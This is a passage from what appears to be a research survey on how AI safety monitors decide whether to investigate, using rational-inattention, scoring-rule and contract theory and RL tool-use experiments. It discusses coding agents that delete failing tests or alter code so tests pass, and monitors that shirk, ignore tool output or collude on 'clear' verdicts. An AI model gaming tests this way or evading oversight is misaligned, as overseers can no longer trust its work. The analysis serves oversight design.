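*Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time* (Hébert and Woodford, 2023) models a decision-maker who gathers evidence over time and can choose what kind to gather. It shows that the probability of each choice in each state is the same as in a static model of rational inattention. *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information* (Morris and Strack, 2019) keeps the type of evidence fixed, as Wald did, and lets it arrive in a continuous stream. It proves that, with two possible states, every distribution of final beliefs whose average equals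 the prior can result from some stopping rule. The expected cost depends only on that distribution, so a static cost function can replace the sequential model.

This allows us to calculate how often an overseer will miss violations without modelling each step. It does not allow us to use mutual information for every overseer. Morris and Strack show that a constant cost per unit of time corresponds to a different static cost, which is proportional to the average increase in

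L(q) = q ln(q/(1 − q)) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q),

where q is the probability of a violation. To obtain mutual information instead, the cost of looking for another moment must be proportional to q(1 − q). Looking is then most expensive when the overseer is undecided and almost free when it is nearly sure. Morris and Strack think this might describe the burden of mental processing but find it "less natural" for physical information gathering. A tool call that uses a thousand tokens uses them whatever the overseer believed beforehand.

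The difference is large when violations are rare. Under mutual information, the highest λ at which inquiry is worthwhile falls by 37 per cent when the base rate drops from 2 to 0.2 per cent. With the constant-cost function in the same two-verdict problem, the corresponding threshold falls by 89 per cent. Both functions imply a base rate below which the overseer should not investigate at all, but it is much higher when every step is penalised equally. The mutual-information figures therefore probably overstate how worthwhile it is for an overseer under a length penalty to look for rare violations.

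The equivalence has other limits. Many different stopping rules can lead to the same final beliefs at the same expected cost, so we could infer little about how an overseer searched from a match between its verdicts and the static model. With four or more states, as when a monitor must distinguish several kinds of violation, no stopping rule that uses Wald's kind of evidence can produce some distributions of beliefs. The proof by Morris and Strack also assumes that evidence arrives in tiny amounts, but one tool call can change an overseer's belief a lot, and the overseer may be unable to gather evidence in smaller amounts.

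### Objections to mutual information

When the cost of a check is proportional to mutual information, it depends on what the overseer already believes. The check that catches 80 per cent of violations provides, and so costs, over nine times as much at a base rate of 50 per cent as at 2 per cent, although the monitor runs the same command and reads the same output. Che and Mierendorff exclude this dependence from their model. In their model, accuracy at each verdict varies with the prior, because a sceptic and a believer choose different sources and stop for different reasons. Rational inattention predicts no such variation as long as the decision-maker investigates.

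Mutual information also takes no account of which facts are hard to tell apart. Dean illustrates this with a choice between two actions in two states. If one state is split into two that have the same rewards, the model predicts the same behaviour as before. Suppose some coding agents delete a failing test, and others change how a program rounds numbers so that the test passes. An overseer should flag both, so the model predicts that the overseer with λ at 0.2 will catch 67 per cent of each, though nobody would expect a real monitor to catch both equally often. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, prove that mutual information is the only member of a broad class of cost functions that ignores every difference between states except their rewards, so a user of the model can't remove this property without changing the cost function.

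*Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026) lists sudden jumps in behaviour among the model's unrealistic results. Suppose policy forbids an agent to delete more than 100 files. The model implies that a monitor can tell 100 deletions from 101 as well as it can tell 1 from 1,000. We expect a real monitor to make more mistakes near the limit.

Several economists have proposed other costs of information. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz derive a family of costs in which the marginal cost of information is constant, so repeating a check costs as much as running it the first time. These costs also allow some pairs of states to be harder to tell apart than others. Morris and Strack note that the cost they found for Wald's problem belongs to this family. The family seems a better starting point than mutual information for an overseer that pays by the token. Bloedel and colleagues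 offer a cost that sorts similar states into groups. The decision-maker first learns which group contains the true state and then learns about the states within that group, with a separate cost for each stage. For example, a monitor might easily see that an agent had edited a test file but find it hard to tell whether the edit was a repair or a trick.

Whichever of these costs is used, there is no agreed answer to what λ is in a language model. A length penalty is an imperfect match because it depends on tokens used, and a long log with nothing relevant in it uses many tokens while removing no uncertainty. Models also have difficulty reading long outputs, but training does not subtract that difficulty from the reward, so it may work more like a fixed capacity, which is how Sims (2003) set up the problem. Matějka and McKay show that the choice formula still holds in that case, with λ replaced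 by the value of a little more capacity. But unlike an overseer that faces a cost for information, one with a fixed capacity would not attend more closely when the stakes rose, and it would have no reason to leave capacity unused when violations were rare.

Economists do not observe λ directly either. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) infers it from people's choices and lets it vary with their characteristics. An overseer's λ might vary with the type of case, since a model may read code more easily than server logs.

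### How to test the model on an AI overseer

Testing the theory requires comparing verdicts with the truth in cases where the experimenter knows it. Caplin and colleagues use data of this kind to recover the cost of attention from behaviour. The experimenter would record how often the overseer flags violations and how often it flags clean cases, then repeat the measurement with different base rates and rewards while keeping the tools the same. The experimenter would have to retrain the overseer for each combination, because the theory describes the best strategy for a given reward and base rate. Changing them only after training would instead test how well the overseer adapts.

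The model's sharpest prediction is about the share of violations among flagged and cleared cases. Suppose that at a base rate of 10 per cent, violations make up 99.3 per cent of flagged cases and 0.67 per cent of cleared ones. The gap between the two log-odds is 10, and since it should equal 2/λ, λ is 0.2. The model then has no free parameters left, and it predicts that the overseer will catch a third of violations when the base rate is 1 per cent and will not investigate at all when it is 0.5 per cent. By contrast, if an overseer always ran the 80 per cent check once and flagged every positive, the accuracy of its flags would depend on the base rate. They would be right 94 per cent of the time at a base rate of 50 per cent and 25 per cent of the time at 2 per cent. Estimating the share of violations among cleared cases would take several thousand cases, because only about seven in a thousand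 would contain one.

Varying the reward tests the model separately. If the reward for a right verdict doubles while the cost of attention stays the same, the gap in log-odds should double too. Caplin and Dean ran this test on people, who responded less than the model predicts. If an overseer's gap did not change at all, that would point to a fixed capacity, or to a training method that cancels the effect of the reward's size. Sorting violations by how well the agent hid them would test the prediction that similar cases are no harder to tell apart, which will probably turn out to be wrong.

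Rational inattention could still explain an overseer's behavior even if the mutual information cost did not fit the data. Caplin and colleagues identify two conditions that the data must meet for any cost of attention to explain them. First, each verdict must be the best one given the cases in which the overseer reaches it. An overseer rewarded for accuracy fails this condition if fewer than half of the cases it flags contain violations. Second, swapping the investigations made under different rewards must not raise the total reward. An overseer fails this condition if it investigates closely when little is at stake and carelessly when much is. Failing either condition would suggest that the overseer has not learned the best strategy for its reward, in which case a better reward alone might not correct it.

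## Contract theory and how to pay for investigation

Optimal stopping theory and rational inattention describe the overseer's best response to a given reward, while contract theory lets the principal choose the reward. In its standard case, an employer hires an expert, cannot watch the work, and later checks the advice against what happened. Economists call this delegated expertise, after Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987). In Osband's *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989), a forecaster can make a forecast more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, and the planner who pays for the forecast can verify neither the cost nor the precision. The payment therefore has to make the forecaster do the research and report the result honestly.

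### Why honest reports are not enough

In moral hazard, as *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) describes it, the principal cannot observe what the agent does and can pay only for an outcome. When the agent is an expert, the hidden action is the research. The usual way to pay for a forecast is a proper scoring rule, which *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) defines as one under which experts do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose an overseer reports a probability r that a case contains a violation, and its score depends on r and on the truth. The rule is proper if, whenever the overseer believes the probability is p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p.

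Let U(p) be the expected score from an honest report. Investigating changes p to p′, so it is worth

E[U(p′)] − U(p).

For every proper rule, U is convex, meaning its graph is straight or curves upwards. This gain is therefore never negative, but it can be zero. A flat payment is proper in this sense, because no report earns more than the honest one, but it gives the expert no reason to investigate. Dividing every score in a proper rule by 100 keeps the rule proper but cuts the gain by 99 per cent. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, warn that under some proper rules the gain is too small for the expert to gather any information.

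The plain verdict reward has the same weakness. It is equivalent to asking for a probability and paying 1 if the report falls on the right side of one half, so U(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p. The graph of U is two straight lines that meet at one half. In the example where 2 per cent of cases contain violations, one check moves the probability of a violation from 0.02 to either 0.246 or 0.004. All three values are below one half, so they lie on the same straight line. The average of U after the check therefore equals U before it, and the overseer gains nothing by checking.

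### The price of effort

In that example, investigation can be worthwhile only with the second check. Checking every case once and each positive a second time takes 1,065 checks per thousand cases and adds 10.35 right verdicts, or about 103 checks for each additional right verdict. The payment for a right verdict must therefore be at least 103 times the cost of a check for the plan to be worthwhile. If half the cases contain violations, a thousand single checks add 375 right verdicts, and the necessary payment falls to 2.7 times the cost of a check.

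The difference is expensive for an employer. Suppose a human reviewer's effort is worth 50 cents per check. The employer must pay about $51 for each right verdict to induce the two-check plan, and because 99 per cent of verdicts are right, that comes to about $51 per case. The checks take only 53 cents' worth of effort per case. The employer spends nearly all the money on verdicts that the reviewer would have got right without checking.

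### Putting the kink at the prior

Li and colleagues look for the proper rule that gives the expert the largest gain from a single investigation. They require every score to lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise the principal could strengthen any incentive just by multiplying the scores. They prove that the graph of U should be a V with its point at the prior, where it can affect the decision to look. The gain is then

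E[max(p′ − p, 0)] / max(p, 1 − p).

In the 2 per cent example, let a right flag pay 1, a right clearance pay 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, and a wrong verdict pay nothing. Before any check, both verdicts have the same expected payment, 0.02. If the overseer makes one check and flags every positive, then in every thousand cases it flags 16 violations, which adds 0.016 to its average payment, and clears 931 clean cases, which adds 0.019. The total is 0.035, up from 0.02, so the check is worth 0.015 instead of nothing. Under the squared-error score, the same check is worth 0.0036, about a quarter as much.

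The principal needs to know the base rate to set these payments, but not how good the overseer's tools are. Li and colleagues show that an estimate of the base rate from a sample is enough. In the example, overestimating the base rate is safer than underestimating it. If only 1 per cent of cases contained violations, the payments designed for 2 per cent would still make a check worth 0.0070, close to the best possible 0.0075. If 5 per cent of cases contained violations, the overseer could earn a lot by flagging every case without reading it, and a check would be worth only 0.0084 out of a possible 0.0375. Li and colleagues also prove that squared error comes within a constant factor of the best rule that ignores the prior, so a principal with no idea of the base rate can do little better than squared error in the worst case.

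The new payments also mean that a flag no longer implies a violation is more likely than not. It implies only that the probability has risen above the base rate, and three quarters of flags are false alarms. This is acceptable if a flag leads to a second examination, or if a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm. A principal who switches off the agent after every flag would need a different rule or a report of the probability itself.

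If the trainer simply wrote these payments into the reward, GRPO would cancel them, just as it cancels a doubled reward. All the rollouts in a group concern the same case, so a right verdict gets the same reward in each, whether 1 or 0.0204, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that difference in scale. The trainer could instead leave out the division, or train on equal numbers of violations and clean cases. With equal numbers, the plain verdict reward already has its kink at the prior, and by the theorem no other bounded rule gives a stronger incentive for a single check.

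An all-or-nothing reward can be the best way to pay for investigation. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu 2026) studies an expert who estimates a quantity and chooses how precise to be. For most common distributions of error, the principal gets the most precision by paying the whole budget if the estimate is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. In Wu's main model, the expert starts with no idea where the quantity lies, so a guess almost never earns the reward. But when violations are rare, an overseer can earn the reward nearly every time by guessing that there is no violation.

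### Searches with more than one step

The best payment rule for one check can discourage a second. When a right flag pays 1 and a right clearance pays only 0.0204, an overseer with one positive result has no reason to check again, because it would flag even if the second result were negative and the probability that a flag is right fell to 0.064. The table compares rules that pay 1 for a right flag and different amounts for a right clearance, when the overseer can make at most two checks.

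| Payment for a right clearance | Value of one check alone | Highest cost per check at which the overseer confirms positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0097 |
| 0.09 | 0.0116 | 0.0118 |
| 0.0204 | 0.0150 | It never confirms them |

The middle rule is the best of these for the two-check plan. It gives the overseer less incentive to make the first check than the last rule does, but still leaves a reason to make the second. It would also cut the employer's bill from $51 per case to about $4.30.

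*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies this conflict over a longer search. In each period, an expert secretly decides whether to make the effort of another look, which may turn up a red flag or nothing. The principal learns the truth at the end. The reward that would best motivate the next look changes with the expert's belief, so the principal might gain from asking for reports along the way and adjusting the payments. But the paper proves that a single final report induces just as much work if any of three conditions holds: finding nothing leaves the belief unchanged, a discovery settles the question, or discoveries can only point in one direction.

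A monitor looking for a disabled test meets the second condition, because finding one is conclusive. A monitor reading ambiguous logs may not meet it, because a log entry can make sabotage seem more or less likely without proving anything. In that case, rewarding interim reports could lead the monitor to do more work if the search is long enough, but never when the search has only two periods.

Li and Libgober also find that the payment available to an expert who has found nothing should not rise over time. A rising payment encourages the expert to wait without working and then report whatever pays best, which they call "shirk-and-lie". A training reward that favoured verdicts given after many turns would create the same problem, since an overseer could use up the turns on calls whose results it ignored.

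Chen and Yu consider experts who can refine a forecast indefinitely. They find that the squared-error score gives the best relative incentive when each new sample changes the forecast only slightly, and that a logarithmic score does when the expert is estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Both scores have curved graphs, so even a small change of belief has some value. A V-shaped rule gives the expert no reason to take another sample once no single result can move the expert's belief back across the kink.

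Li and colleagues show that when one investigation covers several questions, averaging the scores for each can dilute the incentive to investigate. Suppose a monitor reports on ten possible faults, each equally likely to be present or absent, and reading the record has a one in ten chance of settling each. If the monitor's score is the average from the best scoring rule for each fault, reading raises its expected score by 0.05. If the monitor can choose one fault after reading and be scored on that fault alone, the gain is 0.33, because it will probably have settled at least one. This rule would fail if each fault needed its own inquiry, since the monitor would then inquire into only one. For that case, *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) proposes two simple rules, at least one of which is always within a constant factor of the best.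 One adds up the separate scores and caps the total, and the other gives the full reward if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise.

### Risk-averse experts and imperfect checks on the truth

These results assume that experts care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows that experts who dislike risk may misreport their beliefs. Suppose an analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and receives a squared-error score out of 100. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while a report of 0.5 earns 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst will report 0.5.

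Liu and Saona work out how to adjust the payments for a known degree of risk aversion, and the best rule still has its kink at the prior. If the principal wants one rule that makes honesty optimal at every degree of risk aversion, the only informative choice is essentially the plain verdict reward, with its kink at one half. The principal then gives up the stronger incentive that a kink at the prior would provide. Risk aversion doesn't always weaken the incentive to investigate, though. In their example with two equally likely outcomes, the value of a signal rises from 0.25 to about 0.263 as risk aversion increases, then falls towards zero. The results matter most for human inspectors, because reinforcement learning usually aims for a high average reward and so has no built-in risk aversion.

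Imperfect labels are a more immediate problem for AI overseers. In Xia's *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025), the principal never learns the truth and can base payment only on a noisy signal of it, such as early sales figures for a new product. Xia proves that the principal can still induce any investigation the expert is capable of, as long as the signal gives some information about every possible state. But the cost can grow without limit as the signal gets worse. In the 2 per cent example, if one label in ten is wrong at random, the price of the two-check plan rises from 103 to 129 times the cost of a check. If four in ten are wrong, it exceeds 500 times that cost.

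Xia assumes that, once the truth is fixed, errors in the check are unrelated to errors in the expert's findings. This assumption fails if the labeller relies on the same closing report as the monitor. A larger reward would then only encourage the monitor to predict the labeller's mistakes.

### Paying for visible effort

If rewarding verdicts is such an inefficient way to induce effort, a trainer might reward tool calls directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain the danger with the example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher puts more effort into basic skills and less into the other two.

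In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and how much the worker dislikes the work depends only on the total effort. Any bonus for the measured task makes an hour on it more rewarding than an hour on the other, so the worker neglects the unmeasured task entirely. If the job is worthless without that task, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The proof relies on workers being willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as their employer asks.

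For an overseer, making a call is the measured task and using the result is the unmeasured one. Suppose the length penalty is 0.002 for making a call and another 0.02 for reading its output carefully, and the trainer adds a bonus of 0.005 per call. The overseer then gains 0.003 from each call even if it ignores the output. Under the plain verdict reward, the two-check plan in the 2 per cent example is worthwhile only if the reading penalty is less than about 0.0097 per check. The overseer will therefore make as many calls as the trainer rewards, ignore their outputs and clear every case.

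Whether a bonus for calls helps depends on whether making them takes away from reading the results. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can increase effort on both. A model that has already opened a short file may take in its contents with almost no further effort. The bonus then removes the main obstacle, which is opening the file, and the verdict reward is enough to make the overseer use what it finds. When logs are long and the token limit is strict, each additional call leaves less room for reading, and the bonus is more likely to do harm.

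A principal can also pay for findings. Chade and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard*, give the example of a home buyer who can see an inspector's test results but not how carefully the inspector worked. The buyer can base pay on the findings but not on the house's true condition, which may not emerge for years. The best contract rewards whichever finding careful work makes more frequent. When good houses are rare enough, the inspector should earn more for finding problems. But at some proportion of good houses, careful and careless inspectors report problems equally often, and near that proportion, inducing any care would cost the buyer too much.

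An overseer could present the same difficulty. An overseer that checks every case once would get a positive result in 6.5 per cent of cases. A bounty for each positive would favour this overseer over one that never reports anything, but not over one that flags 6.5 per cent of cases at random, unless the trainer verified the evidence. A disabled test is easy to verify, but a suspicious pattern in a log is much harder.

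Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A trainer could reward one model for finding facts that the trainer knows are in the files, and have a second model give the verdict. The first model's reward could not lead it to neglect the verdict, since it would not give one, but it would still need an incentive to look for facts the trainer did not know about.

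### Where the comparison with employment breaks down

A trainer can read every tool call a monitor makes, whereas an employer usually cannot see how hard an expert works. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a principal can set a perfectly measured activity at any level without loss. A trainer can therefore require the monitor to rerun the tests in every case. But the record of calls does not show how useful the effort was, including whether a different file would have been more informative or whether the result affected the verdict. The moral hazard is therefore in the quality of the work rather than the amount, which makes the multitask model a better guide than models with a single kind of effort.

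A trainer also controls much of what discourages an overseer from making an effort. Employers cannot abolish tiredness, but a trainer can remove a length penalty or set it to match what the principal actually spends on computing. Having to offer a reward worth 103 checks for each right verdict is a problem only if something gives the overseer a reason to avoid checks. If that reason is a penalty the trainer chose, reducing it may be simpler than redesigning the reward. Some deterrents remain, such as the risk that a long output will fill the context window.

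A model receives no wage and cannot leave for another job. Contract theorists often assume limited liability, which means the agent never has to pay the principal. Papireddygari and Waggoner explain that without this limit the principal can often pay nothing on average and leave all the risk with the agent. A trainer can use negative rewards freely, and high rewards cost no money. The $51 bill therefore has no counterpart in training. Wu's principal has no other use for its budget, so it resembles a trainer more closely than an employer does, although Wu's expert can still refuse the contract.

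A fixed wage would not make an overseer investigate more during training. If every rollout earns the same reward, GRPO gives each one zero credit and the model does not change. It will investigate as much as its earlier training led it to, which may or may not be enough. Contract theory also assumes that the expert understands the payment rule from the start, whereas an overseer has to learn through trial and error which behavior earns more reward. Rewarding correct flags therefore teaches it little if it almost never finds a violation.

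The scoring rules above need someone to know the truth, which in oversight often requires another investigation. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) studies a principal who never learns the truth and instead pays several experts when their reports match, on the theory that careful experts will agree because they observe the same facts. Azrieli acknowledges that experts can also agree by all giving the same report without looking, but suggests this may be difficult if they can't communicate and neither answer stands out.

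When violations are rare, "clear" is an obvious answer for overseers to settle on. Suppose two overseers each earn 1 for matching verdicts. They always match if both clear everything, but match in only 98.6 per cent of cases if both carry out the two-check plan independently, so investigating lowers their reward. Even an overseer whose partner investigates gains just 0.0011 per case by investigating too, compared with 0.0104 when the reward depends on the truth. Two copies of one model would probably settle on the same uninformed answer even more easily.

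Rewarding agreement is safer when correctness is rewarded too. Gromb and Martimort conclude in *The Organization of Delegated Expertise* that a principal should reward an expert when either the facts or other experts confirm the recommendation. *Parallelism in information production* (1993) also recommends paying for both, and paying more where a correct or matching prediction is harder to make. For overseers, that would mean a larger reward for agreeing on a flag than for agreeing on a clearance.

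Azrieli also describes a proposal by the economist Rahman that does not need a second investigator. The principal secretly tells a worker to shirk and penalises the monitor if it reports that the worker did the job. A trainer can similarly plant violations, such as a test disabled on purpose, so that it knows the correct verdict in advance. The overseer then has to investigate, provided it cannot tell planted cases from ordinary ones by their appearance. If planted violations are cruder than real ones, the overseer will be rewarded for finding crude violations and may stop investigating before it finds subtler ones.

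## Training experiments that reward only the final answer

Planted violations give the trainer reliable labels, but the overseer still has to learn from them by trial and error. Whether it learns to investigate depends partly on how the training algorithm updates the model based on its verdicts. Several research groups have trained agents by rewarding only their final answers. In some experiments the agent almost stopped using its tools, and in others it used them more and more.

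### How GRPO assigns credit

GRPO is short for group relative policy optimisation. Written as a formula, the credit for a rollout i that earns the reward rᵢ is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. The algorithm makes the text of rollouts with positive credit more likely and the text of rollouts with negative credit less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. Because all the steps in a rollout share its credit, opening an irrelevant file gains as much as finding the disabled test if the monitor does both before it flags the case.

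*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the credits in a group always sum to zero, and that updates shrink as the rewards in the group become more alike. When all the rewards are equal, every credit is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these cases zero-variance prompts. *ExTra* (2026) shows that the reward contributes nothing in these cases, though the model can still change slightly if the trainer has added a KL penalty, which pulls it back towards an earlier version of itself. The reward therefore teaches an overseer nothing when all eight of its rollouts miss a violation, just as when all eight clear a harmless case.

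A rollout that differs from all the others gets the most credit or blame. In a group of eight, a single correct rollout receives √7, or about 2.65, while each correct rollout in an evenly divided group receives 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports 3.87 for a single correct rollout among sixteen, and warns that some of this credit goes to correct answers that didn't come from good reasoning. An overseer that correctly flagged a violation on a hunch would still receive 2.65 if the other seven rollouts were wrong.

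### Eight rollouts when violations are rare

Suppose again that 2 per cent of cases contain a violation, and that a check is positive in 80 per cent of violations and 5 per cent of clean cases. In nine out of ten rollouts, the overseer clears the case without running a check. In the tenth, it runs one check and flags the case if the result is positive.

When there is a violation, each rollout has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 chance of flagging it, so the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.92⁸, or 0.487. When the case is clean, each rollout has a 0.005 chance of raising a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in the group is 0.039. On average, a hundred cases include two violations and 98 clean cases, so about one group in a hundred has a rollout that is rewarded for looking and flagging, about four have one that is penalized for it, and the other 95 provide no training signal.

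| What one rollout in ten does | Base rate | Groups per 100 that reward it | Groups per 100 that punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks once, flags a positive | 2% | 0.97 | 3.85 |
| Checks a positive again, flags if both are positive | 2% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Checks once, flags a positive | 50% | 24.3 | 2.0 |

This calculation assumes correct labels, no penalty for checking and no failed calls. It also assumes that the rollouts are independent, including the errors in their checks, which is unrealistic for a test suite that gives the same result every time. If all the rollouts that check a case see the same result, checking is still punished more often than it is rewarded, in about 2.8% of groups compared with 0.9%.

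Flagging after one positive result lowers accuracy from 98 to 94.7 per cent, so an accuracy reward should discourage it. But the penalty applies to the whole rollout, including the check. The two-check plan would raise accuracy, but it starts with the same check, and the overseer may stop making that check before it has tried following a positive result with another. Even if one rollout in ten already follows the two-check plan, 99 per cent of groups carry no information about it.

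Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *F-GRPO*. A group of rollouts of ordinary size can easily miss a rare way of getting the right answer, and the update then shifts probability towards more common ones. Their remedy gives less weight to groups in which most rollouts succeed. With eight rollouts per maths problem, it raised the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent. The same weighting might help an overseer, because the groups that discourage investigating mostly have seven correct rollouts out of eight, while the groups that encourage it usually have only one.

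Trainers can also change the mixture of cases. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, trained a small model to classify documents, for instance to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital. Their variant of GRPO balances the classes in each batch and leaves out documents on which all the rollouts get the same score. On the hospital data, this stage of training raised the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.620 to 0.652. That comparison covers the whole stage, so it does not isolate the effect of balancing. The classifier also had no tools. For an overseer, balanced batches would correspond to the last row of the table, where far more groups reward looking than punish it.

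### Visual agents that stopped zooming in

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained Mini-o3, a visual agent that had already learned to zoom in on parts of a picture, on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space. They rewarded only correct answers. The agent zoomed in during about 20 per cent of rollouts early in training and near 2 per cent by step 80. Over the same training run, its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 54.5 to 59.2 per cent.

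The agent stopped zooming even though Kim and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that weights all the text equally, and left out rollouts that ran over the turn limit instead of counting them as failures. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's update by its length, so it reinforces each word of a short correct answer more than each word of a long one. That bias could discourage zooming, which makes a rollout longer. The agent also stopped zooming when Kim and colleagues trained it on a different set of 6,000 questions, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. They suspect that longer rollouts are still harder to get right, because the agent has to choose an area, read the enlarged image and combine it with what it saw before, but they did not establish the cause.

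An agent that could not zoom at any stage reached 58.1 per cent, only 1.1 points less. Another agent, given a bonus for zooming, zoomed in every rollout and reached 59.9 per cent. The best agent, trained with an added term that encouraged more varied output, reached 62.9 per cent, and it too had almost stopped zooming by the end. The same term did not help an agent without the zoom tool, which scored 57.8 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that zooming helped the agent learn to read pictures and then became unnecessary. They saw similar changes in tool use when they trained another agent, with more tools, on questions about medical images.

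An overseer has less scope than Mini-o3 to learn to work without its tools. Mini-o3 had the whole image from the start and could learn to see more in it, but training can't teach an overseer what is in a file it hasn't opened. At most, the overseer can learn how often such files contain a disabled test and which closing reports tend to accompany one.

### A collapse with a technical cause

A model may also stop making tool calls because it no longer writes them correctly. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small models on tasks that required several calls in a row. Software recognises a call by special markers at its beginning and end. As GRPO training went on, one model began putting these markers in the wrong places. Eventually its output was often just a marker that opens a tool call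 followed by one that ends the turn. Its average score fell from 3.5 per cent to zero.

The model still had the underlying skill. It scored 24.75 per cent on a second benchmark that used a different format for calls, compared with 26 per cent before training. When Hao and colleagues presented that benchmark in the model's usual format, its score fell from 31.6 per cent to zero. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model imitates correct examples, prevented the collapse and brought the average score on the original tasks to between 20 and 26 per cent.

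Kim and colleagues' agent grew more accurate as it stopped zooming, but this model could no longer complete its tasks, so its failure would require a different remedy. If an overseer stops making calls, its trainer should first check whether it is still attempting them, because a better reward for investigation would do little if the calls never run.

### Agents that searched more

The search agent in *SAAS*, nearly half of whose searches were redundant, had almost stopped answering without searching by step 50. Searching was useful for the questions it faced. On seven sets of factual questions, a three-billion-parameter model answered 23.1 per cent correctly from memory, while Search-R1, which trains the same model to use a search engine, reached 41.2 per cent. The training itself may account for some of that 18-point gain, but search must account for much of it.

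A fixed penalty on searches did not solve the problem. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7 per cent at step 100 to 24.3 per cent at step 300, so a penalty that suited one stage of training would not suit the next. Accuracy was lower with the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed.

SAAS instead estimates during training how much search each question needs. For each question, the agent makes one group of attempts with search and one without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search on that question reduces the reward. If none succeeds without search but some do with it, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. Otherwise there is no penalty. Wrong answers are never penalized for searching, and the penalty starts only once accuracy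 has stopped improving under the plain outcome reward.

The three-billion-parameter model trained with SAAS answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly with 1.13 searches per question. HiPRAG, the most accurate competing method, reached 43.6 per cent with 1.89 searches. With a seven-billion-parameter model, SAAS was slightly less accurate than HiPRAG (48.7 against 49.8 per cent) but made 0.97 searches per question instead of 2.19. Applying the penalty from the beginning, instead of waiting until the second stage, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 40.9 per cent.

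The same rule would be dangerous for an overseer. An overseer that clears a clean case without reading it gets the verdict right, so SAAS would classify the case as needing no search and penalise every check. In the example with rare violations, this would happen in 98 per cent of cases. The overseer can't tell which cases are clean before it looks, so it would learn to look less at every case.

In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, with a calculator available. The model learned from examples how to call the calculator before reinforcement learning began. They used RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. During training, calls rose from fewer than one to about one per rollout. On 1,024 new problems, the model's first answer was right 56.6 per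 cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for a model with the same amount of training but no calculator. Xu and Wang emphasise a gap of about ten points, which appears when the model with the calculator has twice as much training as the one without.

The rise in calls may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the examples. When an example already had the right answer, they added a calculator call to confirm it. A model that imitated these examples would make more calls as it solved more problems, even if the calls never changed an answer.

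The choice of algorithm also mattered. Under GRPO, both reward and tool use collapsed after about 30 steps, which Xu and Wang attribute to dividing by an unstable standard deviation. DAPO, which discards groups with identical rewards and samples others, produced the best model, with 66 per cent of first answers right, but discarded 60.7 per cent of groups. The overseer in the 2 per cent example would have to discard about 95 per cent of its groups, so it would need to sample about 20 for each one it kept. Training on those it kept would still punish looking more often than reward it.

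In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that the number of turns with a tool call rose by 65 per cent while agents that solve maths problems were being trained on an outcome reward. They also tested four agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. Access to tools raised these agents' average accuracy on hard problems from 18.3 to 29.1 per cent but lowered it on easy ones from 93.2 to 89.9 per cent. Yet the agents made almost as many calls on easy problems as on hard ones, 1.42 and 1.57 per problem.

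The contrast in accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. Zeng and colleagues called a problem easy if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts without tools, and used the same attempts as the baseline. Some problems will have counted as easy through luck, and accuracy on those would fall in a second test. Luck does not explain why the agents called their tools so often on problems they could usually solve without them.

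### The same reward with different results

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, showed that the same outcome reward can either increase or decrease tool use. They gave a vision-language model two tools, one to enlarge part of an image and one to run code. They made three versions of the model by supervised training on different sets of 2,000 examples. The examples with tools contained one call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. They then gave each version the same GRPO training on the same 16,384 questions.

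| Calls in each tool-using example | Answers that used a tool, before and after GRPO | Effect of tool access on accuracy, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% → 75.0% | −0.3 → 0.0 points |
| Two or three | 58.5% → 20.8% | −14.7 → −2.9 points |
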